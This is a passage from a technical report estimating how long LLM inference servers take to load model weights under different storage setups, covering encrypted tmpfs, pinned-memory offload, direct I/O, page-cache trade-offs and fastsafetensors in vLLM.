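The 37 seconds for tmpfs include 25 seconds to decrypt the model again with one thread, at the rate reported for CryptoTensors. This total applies if the encrypted files are already available. The ranges for offload include the time to pin 101 GB at the rate measured for RTP-LLM, which is about 30 seconds if the eight processes have to take turns and about 4 seconds if they can all pin at once. dm-crypt may slow any of the disk reads.

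By this estimate, direct I/O takes only a second longer than mapped loading from a warm cache, and it doesn't keep 140 GB of plaintext in RAM between restarts. Keeping the standard loader but dropping the cache would make loading about eight seconds slower. Switching loaders may save more time than a warm cache does. When Yoshimura and colleagues added fastsafetensors to vLLM with a 42-line change, the startup time for a 13-billion-parameter model on two A100 GPUs fell from 14.4 to 6.0 seconds.

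The eight seconds matter less when the rest of startup takes longer. In IBM's tests with TGIS, loading the model averaged 92% of the time before the first response, so a slower load delayed users by almost the full difference. On a server like those in NVIDIA's tests, where vLLM spent 80 to 92 seconds on everything except the weights, dropping the cache would lengthen each restart by less than 10%.
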